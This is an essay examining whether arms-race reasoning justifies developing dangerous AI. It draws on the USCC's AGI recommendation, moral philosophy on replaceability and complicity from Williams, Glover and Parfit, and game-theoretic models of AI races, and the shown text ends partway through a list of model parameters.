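# Whether arms-race reasoning justifies developing dangerous AI technology

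## What does the arms-race argument claim?

Proponents of the arms-race argument accept that a technology is dangerous but defend building it because a rival will otherwise get it first, or get it alone, which they think would be worse. Physicists and officials reasoned this way about the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence. American politicians and company heads name China as the rival, and AI companies also worry about each other.

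One official version of the argument appears in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which was published on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners wanted multi-year contracts and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, as well as a "DX" rating from the secretary of defense, which gives a project's orders for scarce goods priority over other orders. The recommendation does not mention safety.

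A few months later, a reporter for Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, about the worry that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken granted that there were risks, but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." The reporter had asked whether anyone would be able to control the technology, but Kuiken answered a question about who should have it. It is easy to confuse these questions when making the arms-race argument, which is a reason to examine its parts separately.

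### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AGI is harder to define. The commissioners defined it as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that such systems would outperform the smartest humans at every task. This second claim is much stronger and comes close to what other writers call superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

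The stakes depend a good deal on which of these is meant. A system that matches a competent engineer is a large economic asset. A superintelligence might give its holder a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for a superiority large enough to allow "complete world domination". A superintelligence might also lead to loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct.

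A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. Racing is narrower than competing. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), defines an actor as racing when its conduct in frontier AI is motivated mainly by the goal of developing it faster than others. It avoids rules that would slow its own work, tries to slow its competitors, and gives up some safety for speed. A company that builds for profit and would continue at the same pace without competitors is not racing in this sense, though what it does may be just as dangerous.

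### The five conditions

Let "we" stand for whoever is making the argument. Five things then have to be true:

1. A rival is really building the technology and can succeed.
2. The rival having it first or alone would be worse than our having it.
3. Our building changes that outcome.
4. Our building does not create more danger than it averts, for instance by speeding up the rival.
5. No less dangerous alternative would do as well.

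The argument holds only if all five conditions are true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This calculation is crude, since the conditions are surely not independent, but it shows that an argument can be weak even when every step sounds plausible.

**A real rival.** Evidence of a rival includes its ability, shown by its chips, money, talent and finished models, and its intentions, shown by what its government orders and pays for. Those intentions may differ from what other countries fear. There was little evidence of China's intentions when the commission wrote. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, repeats the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commissioners cited no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage.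 A country can also race towards something other than AGI, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress because of limits on the industry and Beijing's own priorities.

Kuiken told his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is, and that they should not wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. This position has some merit, since a secret programme would leave few traces. But no finding could correct the assumption, and an official in Beijing could make the same one about Washington.

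The arms-race argument claims that **the outcome would be worse if the rival led**. Assessing this means comparing how each side would use the technology and what would restrain it. Both the rival's record and the checks on one's own government matter. Mateusz points out that powerful AI could concentrate power in a small group at home and erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The comparison also assumes that people keep control of the AI. If they lose control, it makes little difference whose data centre it ran in, and Kuiken's preference for American democracy is no longer a reason to favour either side.

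The arms-race argument claims that building the technology ourselves would change the outcome. Assessing this claim takes two forecasts, one with our effort and one without it, and the difference between them depends largely on whether a small lead would grow. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, sets out the dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and many supporters of strict technology controls think that models able to build their successors without human help could give the front-runner a decisive lead. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, and others see recursive self-improvement as one more step in ordinary development. If Huang's side is right, arriving a few months earlier brings rather little advantage, and a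 crash programme is hard to defend on these grounds.

**The argument assumes that building the technology creates no greater danger than it averts.** But haste can cause accidents, and it can provoke the rival or help it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. American officials read the finding as a reason to punish extraction, and it does suggest that China is weaker on its own than its models make it look. The finding is also a problem for the arms-race argument, because if Chinese developers learn from each new American model, American building helps China advance.

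The arms-race argument claims that there is no better alternative to racing. The best evidence for this would be a serious attempt at an alternative. In a post of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He wants the United States to pause first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Both men want to keep China from winning, but they disagree about whether the alternatives can be ruled out before they are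 tried.

### What advocates of racing assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute four assumptions to people who want to race:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

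These assumptions cover only some of the five conditions. Feasibility and a racing competitor together meet the condition that there is a real rival. The claims about advantage and security meet the condition that the outcome would be worse if the rival led. They are very strong versions of that condition, because a rival could do a great deal of harm with AI without coming near world domination. The assumptions leave out whether building the technology would add more danger than it removes, and whether something safer would work.

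Because of that gap, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can grant all four assumptions for the sake of argument and still reject racing. They argue that a race raises several risks of catastrophe at once, that it makes the opponent likelier to race, and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits. They go on to question the assumptions about the decisive advantage and the racing competitor. They do not say whether a state should race if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what, though they think such certainty unrealistic. A reader who finds it realistic has less reason to accept their conclusion, so the strength of their case depends a good deal on how far America's conduct influences China's.

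Mateusz divides the argument differently, into claims that a decisive AI is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the country could get it soon enough, and that the effort would remain its best bet even after rivals react. The argument depends mostly on the last claim, and by Mateusz's account advocates usually argue for it directly while treating the others as background.

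Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a self-interested version of the argument from a moral one. In the self-interested version, the United States should race if racing is good for the United States. The moral version requires an American victory to be much better for the world, at least for someone who gives people equal weight wherever they live. Someone might believe it would be because they think a liberal democracy is far less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the self-interested version, which they consider less demanding, and hold that the same objections defeat the moral one.

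That seems right for loss of control. The racer's own citizens would be among the victims, and a moral judgement must also count everyone else, including people in countries that have no say in the race. A government can fairly answer that it owes more to its own citizens than to strangers, but such duties do not normally entitle anyone to impose unlimited risk on third parties. Kuiken's remark about American democracy could be a statement of national interest or a claim about what is good for humanity, and mixing the two makes it sound better.

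### Deterring, dominating and building carefully

People also invoke the argument for different ends, of which deterrence is the most modest. Its supporters want enough capability that no rival can attack or coerce them without serious harm to itself, and being a close second may be enough for that. Stefan Bauschard accepts this much in *The Race to What?* (2026), agreeing that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He then asks what it means to lead in AI, in which capabilities, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in models is supposed to become military domination.

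Domination requires far more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead, since a rival with slightly weaker AI could still defend itself, and a rival that steals or copies the leading model can close the gap. Mateusz adds that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will on any of them. Domination is also the most provocative of the three aims, because a state that expects permanent subjection has a strong motive to sabotage its rival, or even strike first, while it still can.

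Others want to build AI more carefully than their rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes this as Anthropic's reason for existing. In his account, not building would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. The company therefore set out to show that care and commercial success go together, and to make rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the related argument that a comfortable lead would leave room for safety work. But a careful builder has to stay near the front for its care to matter, and staying there makes it less careful. By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was not enough and that developers must also slow the growth of AI's capabilities.

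Almost everyone accepts some deterrence, so an advocate can easily win agreement on that aim and then propose a programme that only domination would require. The commissioners wrote of "U.S. AGI leadership" without saying how much leadership they meant or what it was for.

### A state, a company and a person

It also matters who "we" refers to, because some speakers have more alternatives than others. A state has the most, so it must rule out the most before it can say that there are none. It can negotiate, regulate its own companies and restrict what its rival can buy. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement of controls on chips and computing would increase America's advantage over China in computing capacity in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. That would widen the lead without anyone training a more dangerous model, although critics of the controls expect them to speed up China's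 efforts to make its own chips.

The commission has since worked on such tools. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to China's bid to control the whole chain of AI production, from silicon wafers to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), its proposals include independent security assessments for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive American uses, and a rule requiring exporters of advanced chips to show that sales to China would not crowd out American needs. A state's actions also alarm other states more than a company's do, so the danger of provoking a rival matters most when a state is the one acting.

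Unlike a government, a company cannot sign a treaty, though it can support one and slow its own work. If it cites competition with China, it has to explain why the United States would fall behind without this particular company, when several other American firms are building much the same thing. It needs to show that it adds something the others would not, such as greater care, and that its presence does not simply make the others hurry. It also earns money by building the technology, so outsiders have reason to check its claims about the rival.

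One person's choice of job is usually very unlikely to provoke a foreign government or decide who wins the race. The main consideration is how much difference one engineer makes. If the company would otherwise hire someone nearly as good, taking the job adds little to the race but also does little to help the better side win. The person also has options that a government lacks, such as safety research or a different career. Many people who take such jobs rely on a simpler argument, that the work will happen with or without them.

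## If someone else would build it anyway, is it wrong to build it?

The best-known example of someone facing this question is George, a chemist in the philosopher Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot take it because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. The job would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other chemist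 alarms him.

In Bernard Williams's example, George is a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research and told that a more zealous chemist will take it if he refuses. This case for accepting mixes the claim that the work will happen anyway with the stronger claim that someone worse would do it. If the other chemist were just like George, taking the job would make no difference to the weapons, and George might as well have the salary. Because the other chemist is more zealous, George would do some good by keeping him out. The arms-race argument needs the stronger claim, but people who use it often argue only that the work will happen anyway.

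A justification also differs from an excuse. A justified act isn't wrong, whereas an excuse only reduces the blame for a wrong act, perhaps because the person acted in ignorance or under pressure. George's family troubles might excuse him for taking the job even if nothing justifies it.

### What a count of consequences leaves out

Williams thinks utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, would find it obvious that George should accept. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. On this view, if George refuses and the zealot does more harm than George would have, George is responsible for the extra harm.

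Williams adds a second case to show what is wrong with this. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers him, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the others go free, and if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The deaths would in some sense be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. If the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. Pedro and the captain have their own intentions, as do the directors of a rival laboratory.

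People also build their lives around commitments, and opposing chemical weapons may be one of George's. A utilitarian counts that commitment as one satisfaction among many, which George must give up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better total. Williams calls this an "attack on his integrity", because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions. The objection doesn't depend on how bad George would feel. Williams thinks a consistent utilitarian should give such feelings little or no weight, since they would be irrational if taking the job were right.

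Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but supposes that it is probably right for Jim, though not obviously so. He does not fully explain the difference, but he suggests that it may matter whether the people at risk are actual and present, or hypothetical, future or somewhere else. Jim can see the men against the wall, and they are begging him to accept, whereas the victims of a rival's future weapon are only predicted. Someone who builds a weapon against a rival and claims to be in Jim's position therefore needs very good evidence for that prediction. Governments and companies also usually have more than two options, and Williams concedes that examples like these arbitrarily cut off other courses of action, George's perhaps most of all.

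### How much difference does one person make?

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" defends judging acts by their consequences (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). In his example, a weapons scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. A contract killer or a torturer in the South African police could say the same, since someone else would always take the job. Most people would not take the defence seriously from them, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute for anyone who believes that right and wrong depend on consequences.

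Glover first deals with people who say that their act makes only a small difference. Sometimes the scale of a problem misleads them. Saving one person from a famine matters as much as saving one person anywhere else, even though the famine goes on. In other cases the effect on each victim really is tiny. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again.

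Glover concludes that each bandit caused a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch per bandit. Under what he calls the principle of divisibility, when harm is a matter of degree, an imperceptible contribution counts as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. The principle does not cover sharp thresholds such as elections, where a single vote either decides who wins or has no effect on it.

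A large weapons project seems closer to the beans example than to an election, because most workers move it forward a little. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes for a Pomona College ethics course, quotes a student who doubted that this proves much, since one person's share of the harm may be too small to make the act wrong. Everyone in Los Angeles, for example, adds something to the smog. The objection is fair for smog, but if a weapon kills a million people, one ten-thousandth of the harm is still equivalent to a hundred deaths.

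Divisibility does not show that it is wrong for a scientist with a ready replacement to take a weapons job, because the villagers lose the same lunch whichever bandit takes the beans. Glover also doubts that it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If we describe the act fully, as taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person. If we leave out what others will do, the question can lead to disaster. For example, a state in a balance of terror might disarm because it would be good if all states did, and face annihilation because it was the only one that did.

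Glover finds side effects more promising. A scientist who declines can look for more useful research, while whoever takes the job instead probably would not have chosen work for its usefulness. Accepting makes weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion. Refusing on principle discredits it a little and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. The scientist might plan to take the job and work slowly, but that means lying constantly, and the habit is hard to confine to one part of life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. Glover calls these spirals and admits that it is hard to know where they start.

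None of this guarantees that the scientist should refuse. A refusal by Bertrand Russell might have had a large effect, but most scientists have much less influence. Glover accepts that if an obscure researcher has a large family and almost no chance of other work, the consequences may on balance favour taking the job.

### Working out the sum

Glover's scientist knows that someone will replace him, but real applicants can only guess whether anyone would replace them. Derek Parfit's rough draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) gives the standard way to handle such guesses, which is to multiply each possible effect of an act by its chance, then add the good effects and subtract the bad. In his example, an act has a 50 per cent chance of saving twenty people and a 20 per cent chance of killing five, so its expected value is nine lives (0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 9).

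Suppose an engineer is considering turning down a job on a dangerous project. If the engineer refuses, there is an 80 per cent chance that an equally able person takes the job at once, and a 20 per cent chance that the project loses a year. Refusing will most likely change nothing, but the expected delay is 0.2 × 52 weeks, or about ten weeks, which is a lot for one person to achieve.

Ten weeks is only an average, because the project will lose either no time or a whole year. If the engineer's country is six months ahead of its rival, a ten-week delay would leave most of that lead intact, but refusing carries a one in five chance of losing all of it. That risk is a reason not to refuse for someone who fears the rival, but the delay is a reason to refuse for someone who fears the technology itself. The calculation also assumes that one vacancy can hold up the whole project. If the engineer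 would be one of a hundred equally useful people, a year's vacancy sets the project back by less than four days, and the expected delay is less than a day.

Refusing could increase the risk if the replacement is more reckless. To compare that effect with the benefit of delay, suppose the project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the engineer joins, and a year's delay would cut that to 3 per cent by giving other people time to prepare. If the replacement is equally careful and refusing has a 20 per cent chance of delaying the project by a year, the risk after refusing is (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 3) = 4.6 per cent, slightly lower than if the engineer joins. The other rows in the table change one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

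| Assumption | Risk if the engineer joins | Risk if the engineer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement is equally careful | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| The replacement raises the risk to 5.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| The replacement raises the risk to 6% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| As in the row above, but joining also attracts people who speed up the project by three months | 5.5% | 5.4% |

With these numbers, an extra half a percentage point of risk from the replacement cancels the benefit of refusing. In general, refusing is safer when (1 − *p*) × *d* is greater than *p* × *r*, where *p* is the chance of immediate replacement, *d* is the risk that a delay would remove, and *r* is the risk that the replacement would add. As *p* approaches 1, the result depends increasingly on the replacement's added risk rather than on the possible delay.

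As the last row shows, the answer can easily change back if joining also speeds up the project. A respected engineer who joins to keep out someone worse may bring in colleagues, money or prestige, and a project that moves three months faster as a result has less time for precautions. Founders who start AI companies to be the careful builder face the same problem on a larger scale.

Nobody can estimate an unknown person's recklessness to within half a percentage point, and the person making the estimate often wants the job. Glover recognises that if everyone reasoned this way, most people would do it badly and in their own favour. He replies that a consequentialist could consistently accept the reasoning and keep quiet about it. That reply does not help advocates of an arms race, who make their argument in public because they want others to act on it.

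### What people do together

Judging an act only by the difference it makes gives a strange result when several people reason this way at once. Two chemists might each take a weapons job because the other would otherwise take it. Neither makes a difference alone, but if both had refused, the laboratory might have had nobody to do the work. Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that looking only at the effects of one's own act is a mistake, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the harm would have happened without it.

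In Parfit's simplest case, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they kill him. In another case, retold in the New Statesman, a thousand torturers each press a button that turns the switch once on the instruments of all thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, although no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. On Parfit's view, "someone else would have done it" is no defence for members of such a group.

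It is hard to say who belongs to the group. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, criticised Parfit for assuming there is an easy, practical way to assign responsibility for individual acts from the total effects of a set of acts. A weapons project depends on its chemists, but also on its cleaners, taxpayers and whoever published a useful result twenty years earlier. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends a version of Parfit's claim on which merely taking part has no moral weight of its own.

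By 1988 Parfit had given up the idea, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now thought it was enough to consider the effects of each person's act, given what that person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each acted wrongly because he had reason to think he was killing someone. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each was wrong to agree, because neither would have fired without the other's agreement. Even without an agreement, each should hold back if doing so does no harm and there is any chance that the other will hold back too. The consequentialist objection to shooting disappears only when each is certain that the other will shoot.

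Parfit's case of the two men who agree is the most useful for thinking about an arms race. When two governments each announce that they will build a weapon because the other will, each announcement makes the other programme more likely, so the governments are more like those two men than like strangers who happen to fire at the same time. George has a stronger claim to the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, since the zealous chemist wants the job whatever George does. A government has to ask how much of its rival's programme is a response to its own.

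### Sharing in a wrong

Many people think that George would be doing something wrong whatever the consequences, because he would be complicit. A person is complicit when he shares in other people's wrongdoing by knowingly contributing to it. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, whether or not their part made a difference. For example, a lookout at a robbery is still accountable if someone else in the gang would have done the job in his place.

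Glover considers a related idea from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a brave person refuses to take part in lies even if lies come to rule the world. Glover admires such people but distrusts the principle, since others may suffer from one person's refusal to do wrong. If Jim refused to shoot because he could not bring himself to do it, Glover would see an admirable trait that influenced him too strongly. If Jim explained that he was preserving his integrity instead of saving nineteen lives, he would remind Glover of the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is using an onion to pull her out of a lake of fire, and she kicks away the other sinners who cling to it because it is her onion.

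Another limit of the complicity argument is that it applies only when the project itself is wrong. If a government is right to build a weapon against a real aggressor, the engineers who help are not complicit in a wrong. The argument is therefore a good answer to "they would have hired someone else", but it does not settle whether the project should exist.

In *Designed to Kill* (2012), the philosopher John Forge argues that weapons research is wrong because it gives people new means to harm others. He thinks even defence cannot justify it, because a design outlasts the conflict that prompted it and its inventor cannot choose who uses it later. This is a strong point against anyone who cites a present rival, since the design will still exist in twenty years, when the rival may be gone. It is weaker if the rival is about to produce the same design, because then the knowledge will exist either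 way. Forge's argument also applies less directly to dangerous technologies with many peaceful uses, because they are not made to harm people.

### A defence of the weapons industry

MacIntosh, in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, defends weapons makers even when they care only about money. He describes a platoon pinned down by a sniper, with one man wounded. The others could escape, but friendship, duty or principle keeps them there, and they start dying one by one as they try to rescue him. Then a psychopath in the platoon, who wants only to get home, shoots the wounded man, and the survivors leave. The result is better than if everyone had died, and the rest of the platoon did not have to kill a friend. MacIntosh thinks the weapons industry does something similar. Societies need weapons, and people who make them for profit do the job so that others don't have to.

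MacIntosh even argues that the industry does good by selling to whoever can pay. He says outsiders often cannot tell which side in a war is right, but societies with rights, the rule of law and little corruption tend to be richer, so selling to the highest bidder should help better societies on average. An obvious objection is that a brutal state could become rich by finding oil. MacIntosh replies that such states attract few allies and that a better and richer coalition will eventually displace them. He says Nazi Germany would have been displaced even if it had got the atomic bomb first, though he admits he does not know how to define "eventually".

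This is a defence of an industry, and it fits the arms-race argument badly. If bad states always lose their advantage before long, there is less reason to hurry to stop them getting it. If they can keep it, selling to anyone who can pay may give the rival the advantage that the race was supposed to deny it. MacIntosh also thinks that the psychopath who does the dirty work should still face prosecution.

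He also changes George's story, making him a bad chemist who would set the project back by years, so that even a pacifist could accept the job in good conscience. Williams's George is only less zealous than the other candidate. The change makes accepting much easier to defend, but few builders who cite a rival can argue that they would delay the technology, since they usually promise to build it well and quickly.

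### Building a weapon in the hope of never using it

States often say that they build a weapon to deter a rival and hope never to use it. Many religious critics of nuclear weapons still thought this was wrong. They argued that deterrence requires intending to use the weapons if attacked, and that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposes nuclear deterrence but rejects this argument.

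McMahan imagines two countries that face the same nuclear enemy. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have moral scruples, so they avoid deciding what they would do. The enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack them, and under attack they might well fire. Overall, Incertia is more likely than Sinceria to use its weapons, so McMahan finds it absurd that only Sinceria does wrong under the argument from intention.

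In another of McMahan's examples, only the head of state can fire the weapons, and he is bluffing and never would. The bluff protects millions of people with no risk that the weapons will be used, so it seems to be a duty. But the officers below him don't know about the bluff and must intend to fire on command, so the argument from intention would forbid the whole policy. McMahan does not think that real governments work like this. He uses the example to show that the wrong lies in the risk that someone will use the weapons. He proposes instead that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that risks others doing it in one's name.

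This principle seems a better guide for people who build dangerous things. A builder's peaceful intentions matter less than the chance that a later government, a frightened officer or a thief will use what they built. McMahan accepts that much worse consequences from giving up the weapon could override the principle. Anyone who builds something to deter a rival therefore has to compare the risk that it will be used with the danger the rival poses.

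### Excuse or justification?

For a consequentialist such as Glover, the fact that someone else would take the job can justify taking it, although often only weakly. If an identical person would certainly take it and there are no side effects, accepting does no harm, but the only reason to accept is the worker's own benefit. If the replacement would be more dangerous, accepting may be a duty. On Parfit's later view, people should also act on what they have reason to believe. Someone is therefore not to blame for acting on good evidence of a rival that turns out not to exist, but may be to blame if they never looked for evidence. The justification also lapses when the evidence changes, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat recognised when he resigned from the atomic bomb project.

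On Williams's and McMahan's views, the fact that someone else would build a dangerous technology is not enough to justify building it. Neither rules out a terrible act, or a terrible risk, when the alternative is much worse. A state facing an imminent attack might be in a position like Jim's, but a company that expects a competitor to release a similar product next year is much closer to George's.

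People who take complicity seriously should not accept replaceability even as an excuse, because someone who makes no difference to the outcome still takes part in it. They can excuse George on other grounds, such as his children and his lack of work, but that excuse does not cover a well-paid engineer with several job offers. Forge rejects the replaceability argument altogether when it is applied to weapons. Of these writers, only a strict consequentialist could accept "someone else would build it" as a complete defence, and only after checking whether the other builder would go ahead if this one stopped.

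## When is racing the rational choice?

Whether one builder would go ahead often depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A game theorist lists each side's options and how much it values each possible outcome, then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. In game theory, a choice is rational if it serves the chooser's own aims, so the calculations test the self-interested version of the arms-race argument, not the moral one.

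### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who say a country has no choice but to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to describe the view they reject. They think the competition over AI is a trust game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. The table gives one country's payoffs in each game. Its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped, and only the order of the numbers in a column matters.

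| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 5 |
| We race and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
| We hold back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, we get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The rival reasons the same way, so both sides race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Assurances do not help, because each side would gain by cheating even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. Countries that face the same choice many times can sometimes restrain each other by threatening to race later. In a single round, only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, will stop them.

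In the trust game, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing, so it has no reason to race. But if it expects the rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Two countries can therefore be stuck in a race that neither wants, and credible assurances that each will hold back would be enough to end it.

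Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn one game into the other by changing three values. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it is so dangerous, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Lowering the value of a mutual race does not change the game, because racing is still the better reply to a racing rival. The dangers of an arms race therefore do not by themselves show that a country should hold back. Which game a country is in depends on whether it would rather race alone or have nobody race. It may prefer to race alone if it expects to end up safely in charge of the world, but not if it expects to lose control of its AI.

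Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the racers' assumptions imply a trust game. If superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage, and states care most about their survival, a race makes war between great powers more likely. They think a race would also make loss of control more likely and undermine liberal democracy.

We have a little evidence about what the heads of AI companies would prefer. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would back a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. He answered, "I think so". Amodei said, "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers to suggest that each company would slow down if its rivals did. Hassabis's answer fits a trust game,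 but Amodei's fits either a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The games differ in whether a player would cheat if the others held back, and an answer on a conference stage is weak evidence about that.

### What happens when rivals know each other's progress?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first mathematical models of an AI race. The paper came from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If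 it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by taking risks.

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and so, in most cases, do more teams. The surprise was that information can also increase the danger. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and *µ* is 2. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

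| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When everything is public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by its enmity towards its rival, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a rival it hates (*e* = 1) accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because any more caution would let the rival overtake it. A team that does not know where it stands has less reason to reduce safety. But Armstrong and colleagues found that if enmity is low and skill matters little, making everything public can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own capability.

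This result is about knowing how capable a rival is, but knowing whether a rival has stopped can have the opposite effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that raise the risk of a shared disaster as they advance. If each can see at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a company that stops there can count on the other to follow. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or thinks it too likely that the other would never stop, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. An inspector could therefore help to end a race by reporting that a rival has stopped, though reporting that a rival is close behind might make the race worse.

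Some early models also allowed that haste can be good. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of developers who copy whatever strategy pays best. In one scenario, the prize is close and a developer who ignores safety works one and a half times as fast. If ignoring safety carries less than a 33 per cent risk of a setback, the developers are better off on average when they all ignore it. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without any regulation. They cut corners against their collective interest only when the risk is between those figures. But the averages cover only the developers, and bystanders would not accept a one in three chance of being killed, even though a company's owners may accept the same chance of losing their investment.

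### How bad would losing control have to be?

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that limit. In their model two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can race or pause. Four quantities determine what they should do:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
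- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing from a rival's safe victory.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
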